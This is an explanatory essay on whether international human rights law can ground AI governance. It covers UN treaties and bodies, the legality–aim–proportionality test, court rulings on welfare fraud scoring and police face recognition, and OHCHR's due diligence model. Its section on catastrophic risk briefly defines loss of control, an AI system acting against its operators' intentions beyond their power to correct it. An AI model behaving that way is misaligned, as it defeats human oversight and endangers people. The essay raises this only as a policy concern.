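# International Human Rights Law as a Foundation for Global AI Governance

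## What human rights law is and what it would mean to base AI rules on it

International human rights law is the body of treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and secure people's rights. Most of it dates from after the Second World War, and it covers matters including torture, schooling, voting and privacy. Its core treaties do not mention artificial intelligence, but UN officials, lawyers and advocacy groups want it to be the normative foundation of AI governance, meaning the standards that would give more specific AI rules their aims, tests and authority. Their argument is largely about legitimacy. Governments on every continent have already accepted human rights obligations, so they would not have to be persuaded from scratch to accept AI rules based on them.

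How much that head start helps depends on what the law requires and who can make a state comply, and neither is as obvious as the familiar phrase "human rights" suggests.

### The treaties and the duties they create

The founding text of human rights law is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948. It covers civil and political rights as well as economic, social and cultural ones. A declaration is not a treaty and does not bind states directly, but parts of this one have become law. In a fact sheet on its human rights treaties, the United Nations (2012) gives the bans on torture and racial discrimination as examples of customary international law, which binds states because they have come to treat it as binding.

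Work on turning the Declaration into a treaty began at once. The first plan was for a single covenant, but after long discussion the General Assembly asked for two, and it adopted both in December 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects life, privacy, fair trial, expression, assembly and the vote, among other things. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, social security, health, education and an adequate standard of living. The second Covenant allows for poverty by requiring a state to "take steps", to the maximum of its available resources, towards full realisation of these rights, but the state must begin deliberate and concrete measures immediately. AI can raise questions under both Covenants, for example when police run face recognition at a demonstration (the first) or a ministry lets software sort welfare claims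 (the second).

The UN counts nine core treaties. The other seven deal with racial discrimination (1965), discrimination against women (1979), torture (1984), children (1989), migrant workers (1990), disability (2006) and enforced disappearance (2006). Europe, the Americas and Africa also have regional treaties. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and not every state has joined every one.

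Lawyers usually group the resulting duties as duties to respect, protect and fulfil rights. According to definitions from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), reproduced by the University of Michigan, respecting a right means not interfering with it, protecting it means guarding people against abuses, and fulfilling it means taking positive action so that people can enjoy it. For example, a police force respects equality when it stops using a discriminatory algorithm, and a parliament protects equality when it forbids employers to use one.

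For AI, the duty to protect probably matters most, because private companies build the leading systems and human rights treaties generally place no direct obligations on companies. The law reaches developers through the state, which has a positive obligation (a duty to act, not just to refrain from acting) to regulate private conduct that would damage rights. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), an expert interpretation of the first Covenant's article on opinion and expression, applies this duty to private threats to free speech, but only where the right can apply between private parties. Disputes are usually about how much regulation the duty requires in a given case. Companies also have their own responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), but that standard is not legally binding.

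### What the institutions can and cannot do

The names are easy to confuse. The Human Rights Council consists of governments, the Human Rights Committee consists of independent experts, and OHCHR is a UN office with its own staff.

Better World Campaign's *The Human Rights Council and the Office of the High Commissioner* (2025) rightly calls the Council a political body. Its 47 member states debate resolutions and adopt them by consensus or majority vote. The Council's decisions are not legally binding, as OHCHR (2018) acknowledges in a booklet about the Council, but they are soft law, meaning that they guide conduct. They can still be useful. ISHR's *Negotiating resolutions*, a training text for advocates, treats a state's vote in favour as a public commitment that campaigners can quote back to that state.

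The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) documents abuses, advises governments and serves as the Human Rights Council's secretariat. It can publish a legal opinion about an AI system but cannot order anyone to switch the system off.

Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the Council appoints to follow one theme or one country. According to Northeastern University's *Special procedures*, they serve in a personal capacity for at most six years, and in October 2022 the Council oversaw 46 thematic and 13 country mandates, some of them held by working groups. Much of their work is writing letters about alleged violations. According to UN Human Rights Council figures, 665 such letters went to 124 states and 145 non-state actors in 2024, and had drawn 349 replies by the time of the count. A rapporteur can therefore write directly to a technology company, which most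 bodies set up under human rights treaties cannot do, but cannot compel an answer.

A treaty body is a committee of independent experts that monitors one treaty. Each committee examines the reports that states submit and recommends changes. It also publishes general comments, which are authoritative but non-binding interpretations of the treaty. Most committees can also hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have separately agreed to the procedure. According to the United Nations fact sheet, the committees cannot enforce their recommendations.

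Their decisions on individual complaints fall somewhere between advice and court judgments. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No 33* (2008) acknowledges that the Committee is not a court, but calls its findings an "authoritative determination" and says states must use whatever means they have to give effect to them. This is the Committee's own account of its authority, and the same document records that some states have rejected its findings in whole or in part, sometimes after participating fully in the case.

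The European, Inter-American and African human rights courts can each issue a binding judgment that a state has violated human rights. They hear cases against governments, not companies. LSE's *International Human Rights Law* explains that a complainant must normally exhaust domestic remedies first, unless those would be ineffective or unreasonably slow. Coliver, in *Article 19*, observed in 2011 that Asia and the Middle East did not yet have regional bodies to adjudicate human rights. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, is subject to a regional human rights court. National courts fill part of the gap. Jones notes in *AI governance and human rights* (2023), a research paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that people in many countries can challenge a government's violation of rights in a domestic court and obtain a binding ruling.

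### The three-part test

Rights can conflict with each other and with public interests, and human rights law has a standard test for handling these conflicts. A state may restrict certain rights, such as expression and assembly, only if the restriction is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. General comment No. 34 explains how the test applies to expression and requires the state to show the legal basis for any restriction.

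Suppose a government wants to stop people from using AI to send threatening messages to voters. It needs a published law, precise enough for people to know what it forbids. A law that let officials remove "harmful AI content" as they see fit would probably fail, because the UN Human Rights Committee does not allow a law to give unfettered discretion to those who apply it. The law also needs a legitimate aim, and protecting the right to vote is one. Finally, the law must be necessary and proportionate. The Committee accepts that a state may protect voters from intimidation or coercion, but not in a way that impedes political debate, including calls to boycott a non-compulsory vote. A narrow ban on threats could pass, but a ban on all machine-written political messages would also cover ordinary campaigning, and Media Defence, which supports journalists in court, stresses that restrictions must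 not be overbroad.

Some rights allow no such weighing. No circumstances justify torture or slavery. Freedom to hold an opinion is also absolute, unlike freedom to express one. The freedom to hold an opinion could matter a good deal for AI systems that influence what people believe, but Jones points out that its boundaries remain unclear because hardly anyone had tested them before an online influence industry appeared.

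"Absolute" is also narrower than "non-derogable", a term for rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency. Freedom of religion is non-derogable under the first Covenant, but a state may still restrict religious practice for reasons such as public safety. The Atlas of Torture lists the ban on arbitrary deprivation of life among the rules the Human Rights Committee treats as non-derogable, but deciding which deaths are "arbitrary" still requires judgment about which ones the state should answer for.

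### Limit, source or sufficient law

The proposal to base AI rules on human rights law has at least three versions. In the weakest, rights are only a limit, and legislators may write AI rules for any reason as long as neither the rules nor the systems they permit violate rights. In a stronger version, human rights law is the source of the rules, so legislators take their aims from the treaties and test each provision for necessity and proportionality. In the strongest, existing law is sufficient, and courts and regulators need only apply it.

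The difference shows in a concrete rule, such as a requirement that developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. If rights are only a limit, they provide no reason to have the requirement and only constrain how it operates, for instance by protecting the privacy of users whose data the testers see. If rights are the source, the requirement exists because the state must protect people's lives and health, and its burdens have to be proportionate to that aim. The view that existing law is sufficient goes much further, since no parliament would need to pass the requirement if a court could derive it from duties the state already has.

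OHCHR's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), written for the negotiation of a UN agreement on digital cooperation, treats human rights as both a limit on AI and a source of rules for governing it. It asks states to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and to make human rights the overarching framework for every topic in the Compact. Its position on whether existing law is sufficient is mixed. OHCHR does not want states to reopen agreed norms, because a new negotiation might weaken the protection people have now. But it asks for a lot of new national law, including data privacy statutes, mandatory human rights due diligence for technology companies (a continuing process of finding, preventing and reporting harm to people's rights) and moratoriums on high-risk systems until safeguards exist.

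Jones also takes human rights as the baseline and starting point for AI governance, but calls them "necessary but not sufficient". The recommendations that Chatham House published with the paper include a new set of UN principles on AI and human rights, further treaties or soft law, and national regulation that cuts across sectors. The call for new treaties is in some tension with the paper, because Jones argues for the existing framework partly on the grounds that geopolitical deadlock makes agreement on a new one unlikely, and the same deadlock would presumably hold up new treaties. The two positions are compatible if the new instruments only spell out what states have already accepted, but less so where AI rules need a threshold or prohibition that nobody has yet agreed on.

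The digital rights organisation Access Now is the most insistent on hard limits. Its *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) calls on the UN to name the applications that are incompatible with human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and to work to prohibit them. It also treats rights as a source of rules, calling for new global norms rooted in rights law. It considers existing law inadequate, and complains that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both invoke human rights but contain so many exemptions that they make a mockery of the idea.

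So none of the three argues that existing rights law can govern AI by itself, and the objection that it can't refutes none of them. They do need to show that rights law is a good starting point and that it affects what gets added.

### Why not ethics principles?

The main rival, when these arguments took shape, was the voluntary ethics code. Companies, governments and professional bodies had written a great many of them. Jones cites an inventory of more than 165 sets of guidelines, and a 2020 review by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues of 36 prominent ones. In that review 23 of the 36 sets referred to international human rights, and five used them as a framework. (Jones's main text gives the second figure as around 15 per cent of the sets that mention rights. Five of 23 is nearer 22 per cent; five of all 36 is about 14.)

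Advocates' first objection to the codes is that they lack legal force. OHCHR argues that states are already obliged to follow human rights standards, so AI rules based on those standards could come faster and with less negotiation. This argument holds for states but much less for companies, which the law affects only once a state turns its duty to protect into national legislation.

Human rights law is also backed by institutions. In many countries, a person wronged by an algorithm can take a rights claim to court, but as Jones points out, courts do not provide remedies for breaches of ethics. This seems the strongest of the arguments for basing AI rules on human rights law, at least for people who live where a court will hear their claims.

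The vocabulary of human rights law is only partly shared for now. Diplomats at the UN and the Council of Europe use it, but on Jones's own evidence most engineers do not. Of more than 180 papers at a leading 2022 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, three mentioned human rights in their abstracts. At RightsCon, a large conference on technology and human rights, 11 per cent of attendees that year came from the private sector and 4 per cent from government. Jones takes these numbers as a reason to bring the two communities together.

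Another argument for human rights law over ethics is that it is more precise. Jones quotes Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, as saying that when everyone brings their own ethics, "it's mine against yours." A company can define fairness to suit itself, while a term in a treaty has decades of interpretation behind it. The contrast is real but less sharp in practice. Some ethics documents, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI, put human rights at the top of their list, and Jones regards ethics as a useful complement that can move ahead of regulation.

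A precise method also does not guarantee agreement on results. On face recognition, Jones concludes that human rights law does not require a ban on systems that are properly constrained and have a good security justification. OHCHR asks for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until the authorities can show that it is accurate and respects privacy. Access Now wants biometric mass surveillance prohibited. They differ partly because they have different systems in mind. But all three are sympathetic to human rights law and still reach different policies, so someone with authority has to choose between them. Human rights law contributes a fixed set of questions and a place to argue them, which is more than most ethics codes provide.

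### The objection from catastrophic risk

Human rights law often deals with harms like those in the examples so far, in which a government or company does something to identifiable people and they seek redress. Some of the most serious worries about AI are different. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Another is weapons uplift, the added ability an AI system gives someone to make or use a biological, chemical or other mass-casualty weapon. Critics can reasonably say that human rights law was not made for such risks.

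The machinery of human rights law does look badly suited to catastrophic risks. Before a catastrophe there may be no victim to bring a complaint, and afterwards a remedy may be worth nothing. Complainants must usually go through the domestic courts first. States report to most treaty bodies every four or five years, and the United Nations fact sheet mentioned a two-year backlog at some of them, which is a long time in AI development. The treaties contain no method for measuring a model's capabilities and no threshold at which a developer must stop. Jones acknowledges that human rights law and its interpretation take time to develop, while technology moves quickly.

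Many advocates have also shown little interest in the problem. Access Now describes the focus on existential risk as a distraction from real harms and dismisses "science fiction risks that will never materialize". This dismissal is a forecast about technology and has no basis in any treaty. Global Partners Digital's *What would a human rights-based approach to AI governance look like?* (2023) likewise contrasts AI's effects on people's rights "in the here and now" with talk of human extinction. OHCHR's list of priority sectors for AI regulation includes law enforcement, education and finance, and its chapter on AI does not discuss loss of control or weapons. There are exceptions, such as *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023) from IHRB, a research institute on business and human rights, which starts from some scientists' warnings about uncontrolled AI.

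Defenders of the proposal can point to ways the human rights system can address harm before it occurs. The Human Rights Committee can request interim measures when a state's action threatens irreparable harm, as it does when it asks a state to halt an execution while a complaint is pending. OHCHR argues for moratoriums because assessing a technology's risks takes time and people should not bear those risks in the meantime. It had face recognition in mind, but the reasoning could also apply to other technologies. The harder question is whether a state's duty to protect people extends to a disaster that may never happen and, if so, whether the duty is specific enough for a regulator to act on.

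## Court rulings on police and welfare algorithms

Courts have already applied human rights law to automated systems, though for harms much more ordinary than catastrophes. The best-known cases come from Europe and are based on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty that both national judges and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg apply. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence. Any interference by a public authority must pass a version of the three-part test of legality, legitimate aim and necessity.

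Between 2020 and 2023, claimants won three cases over police and welfare algorithms, against the Dutch government, a Welsh police force and the Russian state. They did not all win at the same step of the test, and what the government could do next depended heavily on the step.

### A secret fraud model in the Netherlands

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a tool the Dutch government used to look for people who might be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. It grew out of earlier data-matching projects. In one that began in 2005, officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Legislation for SyRI came in 2014 and, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, went through parliament without meaningful debate, despite harsh criticism from the data protection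 authority.

A SyRI project began when several public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the minister of social affairs to run one. The law listed 17 categories of data that they could pool, including records on work, tax, housing, property and past fines. A data processor replaced the names with pseudonyms and linked the files. A risk model then gave each person points for indicators of possible fraud, with more points for rarer ones. One example in the legislative history was a person who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles in a short time. Analysts at the labour inspectorate reviewed those who scored above a cut-off. Anyone still under suspicion became the subject of a "risk report", which the authorities could keep for up to two years without telling the person.

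A coalition of civil society groups and two writers sued the state, joined by a trade union federation. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court decided most of the legal test in the government's favour. Nobody disputed that SyRI interfered with private life or that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The claimants disputed that there was a pressing social need for such a tool, but the court found that there was, citing uncontested government figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The legislation failed on proportionality, so the court did not decide whether it was clear enough to count as "law".

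SyRI failed in court mainly because of secrecy. The government maintained that it merely compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, but would not disclose the model or the indicators, arguing that people might adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check the description, see how anyone could contest a risk report, or tell whether the model singled people out for being poor or having an immigrant background. They took the danger of such discrimination seriously, partly because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. They also objected that no independent body reviewed a whole project in advance, since each agency decided only whether its own data were necessary.

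The claimants succeeded because the state could not demonstrate that SyRI had adequate safeguards. They did not have to show that it had wrongly flagged anyone, which makes the ruling a useful precedent for challenging systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Much the same reasoning would presumably apply whether a government refuses to explain its model or is unable to.

The court declared the SyRI provisions to have no binding effect. Philip Alston, who had supported the claimants as a UN rapporteur, said the court had ordered an immediate halt to SyRI in a statement published by Scoop as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). Strictly speaking, the judges removed the tool's legal basis rather than ordering a halt. They left in force the more general provision that lets agencies share data to combat fraud, and they did not consider risk profiling unlawful in itself.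 Parliament could still legislate again with better safeguards.

### Live face recognition in Cardiff and London

South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles to scan crowds at public events. Software scored each face for similarity to those on a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two images and decided whether to alert colleagues nearby. If there was no match, the system deleted the face data immediately. Over about 50 deployments, the system may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of them of people of no interest to the police.

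Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that police facial recognition cameras had caught him twice, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. No officer stopped him or tried to identify him. A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Tomlinson (2020) calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

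Bridges won at the first step of the test. The judges held that the interference was not in accordance with the law because the rules gave officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. They accepted that more intrusive measures need more precise rules. They considered live face recognition more intrusive than keeping notes on a person's public activities but less intrusive than retaining fingerprints and DNA, because it was new and automated and took sensitive data from large numbers of uninvolved people. One watchlist category, people "where intelligence is required", could have covered anyone who interested the police. The police documents described the kinds of events at which the force had tried the system but did not limit where it could be used.

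This settled the Article 8 claim, but the judges also considered proportionality and would have sided with the police on it. They reasoned that the effect on Bridges was negligible and that scanning many other people did not make it weightier. This reasoning is hard to accept as a general approach to mass surveillance, because the number of people affected is a large part of the objection. The judges did allow that a court might have to count everyone affected if a claimant challenged a general policy rather than two particular deployments.

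Bridges also won under a British statute that requires public authorities to consider how their decisions affect equality. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and had seen no sign of racial or sex bias. But the officer could not know the make-up of the crowds, because the system had deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert. The manufacturer cited commercial confidentiality and would not release details of its training data. The judges held that the police had never properly tried to learn whether the software was biased, and that a supplier's secrecy did not relieve them of the duty to do so. They made no finding that the software was biased.

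The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully but awarded no damages and imposed no ban, so a force that wrote tighter rules could carry on. A second case shows how far such rules can go towards satisfying a court. In April 2026 the High Court ruled on the London force's policy for live face recognition in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The law firm CMS reports in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* that the system had mistaken Thompson for a brother who was on a watchlist, and that police had stopped him.

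The claimants relied on the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. They argued that the policy left officers too much choice over where, why and against whom to use live facial recognition, but not that the technology was inherently unlawful (CMS, 2026). The judges disagreed and upheld the policy. They also described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that the challenge was framed narrowly and left significant questions unanswered as a result. Both claimants said they intended to appeal, as Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

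Both cases were mostly about the quality of the written rules, which explains why Thompson lost even though the police had stopped him by mistake, while Bridges won without having been stopped. Human rights law obliged the police to have rules that limit who goes on a watchlist and where the cameras go, which is a real gain for passers-by, but it did not settle whether police should scan crowds at all.

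### A protester on the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prosecution over peaceful protests. Photographs and a video appeared on a public Telegram channel without identifying Glukhin. The police identified him in less than two days and arrested him at a metro station a week after the journey. By his account, officers told him that the metro's face recognition cameras had found him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not giving notice of a solo demonstration involving a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

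In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether the police had used facial recognition at all. Russian law did not require them to record its use or to tell Glukhin about it, and the government did not answer when the court asked directly. The court inferred that the police had used it from the speed of the identification, the lack of any other explanation, and the government's reliance on a decree about metro cameras. Without such an inference, a state could defeat many claims of this kind by keeping no records.

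The judges accepted that Russian statutes gave the police some legal basis for their actions but strongly doubted that those statutes were precise enough. The law allowed the use of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", without limiting the situations or the people concerned. The judges then assumed that the police had a legitimate aim, preventing crime, and decided the case on necessity. They found that face recognition was highly intrusive and that its live use needed the highest level of justification. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions. The authorities' only justification was a minor administrative offence by a peaceful man who had blocked no traffic and damaged nothing. The judges found no pressing social need for the measures and said the practice could frighten others away from protesting.

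The seven judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8 and held that the conviction had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression. They awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. Their judgment quotes parts of a 2020 report in which the UN human rights chief discouraged face recognition at peaceful assemblies. Non-binding UN work can therefore at least reach judges who issue binding rulings.

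Glukhin won because the judges found that the police operation against him was not necessary, so a better-drafted law alone would not have justified it. But they expressly declined to decide whether police use of face recognition is justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, writes that the judges treated the technology as highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights.

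The judgment probably served mainly as a public record of what Russia did and helped other protesters in Moscow little. Russia had ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022. The court kept jurisdiction over earlier events and held that Russia still had a duty to cooperate, but the Russian government had sent it nothing since March 2022. Moscow's network of face recognition cameras had also grown, from about 175,000 in September 2020 to more than 220,000 in 2022.

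In 2026 Austria's data protection authority, a regulator rather than a court, ruled that the police had unlawfully used face recognition in connection with a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023. Voice of Vienna's *Austrian Police Face Backlash Over Illegal Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the authority found no clear legal basis for it. The digital rights group epicenter.works, which brought the complaint, writes in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition to be unlawful* that the police compared a photograph from the protest with more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person.

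### Why these claims could succeed

In all three leading cases, the defendant was a state or one of its police forces, and the companies that supplied the software did not have to defend it. The Bridges ruling puts some indirect pressure on suppliers, since a police force that must check for bias has reason to avoid a supplier that prevents it from checking. But that pressure depends on the state being a customer, so it would not reach a company that trains a powerful model and sells access to private users.

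The claimants also needed standing, a sufficient connection to the harm to bring a case, which is hard to prove when processing is secret or automatic. In The Hague, the two writers lacked standing because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. The case survived because Dutch law allowed some of the organisations to sue in the general interest. In Cardiff, the system deleted faces automatically, so nobody could check whether it had scanned Bridges, and the police conceded the point for practical reasons. In Glukhin's case, the judges had to infer from Russia's silence that the technology had been used on him. A less accommodating opponent or court might have stopped Bridges's or Glukhin's case early.

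The challenges also required a court with power over the defendant. The Dutch constitution requires judges to apply treaty provisions that bind everyone, so a district court could set aside national legislation. In Britain, the Human Rights Act 1998 allows people to rely on Convention rights in domestic courts. The Hague judges could also have applied the privacy article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but they did not because it offered the same protection as Article 8 in this case. They relied on the regional treaty instead, although much of the proposal's claim to legitimacy comes from UN treaties such as the Covenant.

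Outside Europe, a national constitution can sometimes offer similar protection. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that constitutional protections forbid an arrest based solely on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, and that the detective could not claim immunity at that stage. The suit is still undecided, and the ruling rests on the US Constitution, not a human rights treaty. The ruling is therefore evidence that courts can protect people from careless use of AI, but not that they need international law to do so.

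A claimant with standing, a state defendant and a competent court can still lose, as Thompson did. Litigation is also slow. The SyRI judgment came almost two years after the summons and six years after the legislation took effect. Bridges waited more than two and a half years from the first deployment he complained of, and Glukhin almost four years from his arrest. Those delays are tolerable, if unpleasant, when the harm is a fine or a face scan and a later ruling can still change the practice.

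SyRI is the most encouraging precedent for preventing harm, because the court struck down legislation without proof that it had injured a particular person. Still, the government was already running the system. In Bridges, counsel asked the judges to consider what would happen if the police connected face recognition to the country's whole network of cameras and could follow people everywhere. The judges declined, saying that a court could deal with such a use if it arose. A court could well give the same answer to a claim about an AI model that a company has not yet built. Climate litigants have similarly struggled to establish who counts as a victim of future harm.

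## The UN rights office's due diligence model for states and companies

Human rights due diligence is meant to begin while a company is still designing an AI system or a ministry is still deciding whether to buy it, whereas courts usually deal with a system only after it is in use. Due diligence is the most developed working method the UN human rights system has for AI, and in June 2026 OHCHR set out what the method requires of states.

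### The Guiding Principles

The method comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011. They have three parts, usually called pillars. States have a duty to protect people from human rights abuses by businesses. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to those rights and dealing with any harm they are involved in. Victims should have access to an effective remedy, whether from a court, a regulator or a company's own complaints procedure.

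The difference between "duty" and "responsibility" is deliberate. The state's duty comes from existing treaty law, while the company's responsibility is a non-binding standard that applies wherever the company operates, regardless of how the local government behaves.

A company's responsibility depends on how it is involved in a harm. A developer that trains a model on stolen medical records causes harm, while one that adapts its software to help a police force track dissidents contributes to it. Both should stop and help repair the damage. A cloud provider whose customer runs a discriminatory hiring tool may be directly linked to the harm only through its services. It should use whatever leverage it has over the customer and, if that fails, consider ending the contract.

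### Due diligence step by step

The company first identifies the harms it causes or might cause, checking against all internationally recognised rights and consulting the people who could be harmed. *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026), a UN Global Compact guide for businesses, covers harms as different as algorithmic bias against marginalised groups and the water and energy consumption of large data centres.

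The company then acts on what it has found, for instance by changing a design, restricting who may use a product or dropping the product. It tracks whether these measures work, partly by asking the people affected, and reports publicly on what it has done. It repeats the cycle because developers update their models and customers find new uses for them.

Human rights due diligence resembles ordinary corporate risk management, except that it addresses risks to people, whether or not they also threaten the company. A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irremediable. Severity has three components: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it would be to restore the victims to their earlier position). A wrongly rejected job application is normally less severe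 than a wrongful imprisonment, but a hiring tool that unfairly rejects a million people has a wide scope.

OHCHR has applied this method to AI in stages. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, called for a moratorium on AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. ITPro's *UN high commissioner calls for ban on harmful AI tools* reports that OHCHR also recommended due diligence and suggested that governments keep registers of the systems in use. A 2025 OHCHR report addressed technology companies. According to a summary of it, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, OHCHR wanted states to require due diligence throughout the AI lifecycle, companies to set up grievance mechanisms, and investors to favour firms that respect human rights.

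### What OHCHR asked of states in June 2026

OHCHR published its report on states' own due diligence on 18 June 2026, according to University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, and the UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled the report's presentation for 26 June. Because governments often use AI on people themselves, the report treats due diligence as a state's own duty as well as something it should demand of companies.

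García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* traces how OHCHR bases its legal argument for due diligence on general international law that predates AI. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that crossed the border and damaged land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. OHCHR also draws on the Inter-American Court's May 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency, which calls for "enhanced due diligence", meaning forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science, with independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedy.

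Under this standard, a state is responsible for harm it knew about or should have known about. Researchers have documented algorithmic bias and automation errors so thoroughly that, in OHCHR's view, governments can no longer claim ignorance of them. This seems right, but applying the whole climate standard to AI is harder to justify, because the Inter-American Court's opinion is advisory and regional, and climate scientists have far better measurements of their subject than AI researchers have of theirs.

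OHCHR identifies several features that make AI hard to supervise. The systems are opaque, especially when several AI agents act on one another's output. They use large amounts of personal data. They scale quickly, so a small error rate can affect a whole population. Their supply chains cross borders, and a system may involve data labellers in one country, a cloud provider in another and a government user in a third, with no state overseeing all of them. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that OHCHR therefore wants assessments to cover collective and cumulative harms as well as individual ones.

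OHCHR names law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare administration and military applications as high-risk uses. In these areas it invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. If a government cannot adequately assess or reduce a system's risks, it may have to do without the system. García Salamanca concludes that this in effect moves the burden of proof to the state, which must show that deployment is safe before anyone has to prove an injury. The Hague court reasoned similarly about SyRI, but only after the government had started using it.

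Including military applications is probably the most ambitious part of the model, because governments usually exempt the military from AI rules. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, for example, has exemptions for national security and defence. OHCHR reasons that AI-assisted military decisions can cost lives, so due diligence matters at least as much there as in a welfare office. But it may be hard to persuade defence ministries to publish their assessments.

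OHCHR's general recommendations for public bodies are public registers of AI systems, published impact assessments, independent oversight bodies and a right to contest AI-assisted decisions before a human reviewer. The office also wants states to stop excessive trade-secret claims from blocking access to justice, which would have helped the judges in the Cardiff face recognition case.

Human review can easily become a formality. Volker Türk, the current High Commissioner, gave a usable test for it in a session of the UN's AI governance dialogue, transcribed in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*. A named person must have the authority, competence, time and independence to oversee the system, and the power to change or stop it. An official with four minutes per case and a target to meet would fail this test.

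### Procurement

Governments buy much of their AI from private suppliers, and a good time to question those suppliers is when buying. OHCHR found that many countries have general requirements for public authorities to carry out impact assessments but no binding standards for buying AI. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which holds one of the Council's expert mandates, had examined the problem in more detail a year earlier in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025). It drew on more than 75 submissions from states, companies, civil society organisations and academics.

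It found that public bodies are in a weak position when they buy AI systems. A few large firms design most systems, so a public body has little choice and can become dependent on one supplier. Officials often know much less about the technology than the vendor and have little time to check its claims. Agencies are often open about low-risk uses, while defence and intelligence bodies deploy AI with little or no transparency. The EU's AI Act exempts law enforcement and migration authorities from listing their high-risk systems in a public database.

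Some governments have started to use their purchasing power. Chile uses standard tender language to ask suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, data protection proposals and bias analyses. Rwanda plans to train its procurement departments. The Working Group also wants to shift the burden of proof to AI providers when people seek redress, according to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025).

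The Working Group's report deals mainly with "narrow AI", built for specific tasks, and with organisations that buy or use AI rather than develop it. The Working Group says human rights duties apply at every stage, but it leaves the development of general-purpose models to others.

### A ministry buys a tool to assess asylum claims

Suppose a ministry receives 40,000 asylum claims a year and has a long backlog. A vendor offers software that scores how credible each applicant's account is by comparing their interview with their earlier statements and with reports on their home country. Caseworkers would see the score before deciding.

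Due diligence should start before the ministry writes the tender. Its assessors list the people who could suffer harm, including torture survivors, children and speakers of languages the software handles badly. They talk to refugee lawyers, interpreters, doctors and former applicants. A doctor might point out that traumatised people often give inconsistent accounts of real events, so a tool that flags inconsistencies could penalise the applicants with the strongest claims. A lawyer might ask whether the vendor trained the software on past decisions and, if so, how many of them courts later overturned.

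The assessors then rank the harms. The worst is returning someone to torture, which human rights law forbids absolutely, though a leak of interview records or longer delays would also be serious. If half of the 40,000 claims are well founded and the software wrongly marks down 3 per cent of those, it disadvantages 600 people a year. Caseworkers would catch some of these errors. For the other people, the harm would be grave and may be irreparable, so the risk of wrongful return ranks first even if a data leak is more likely.

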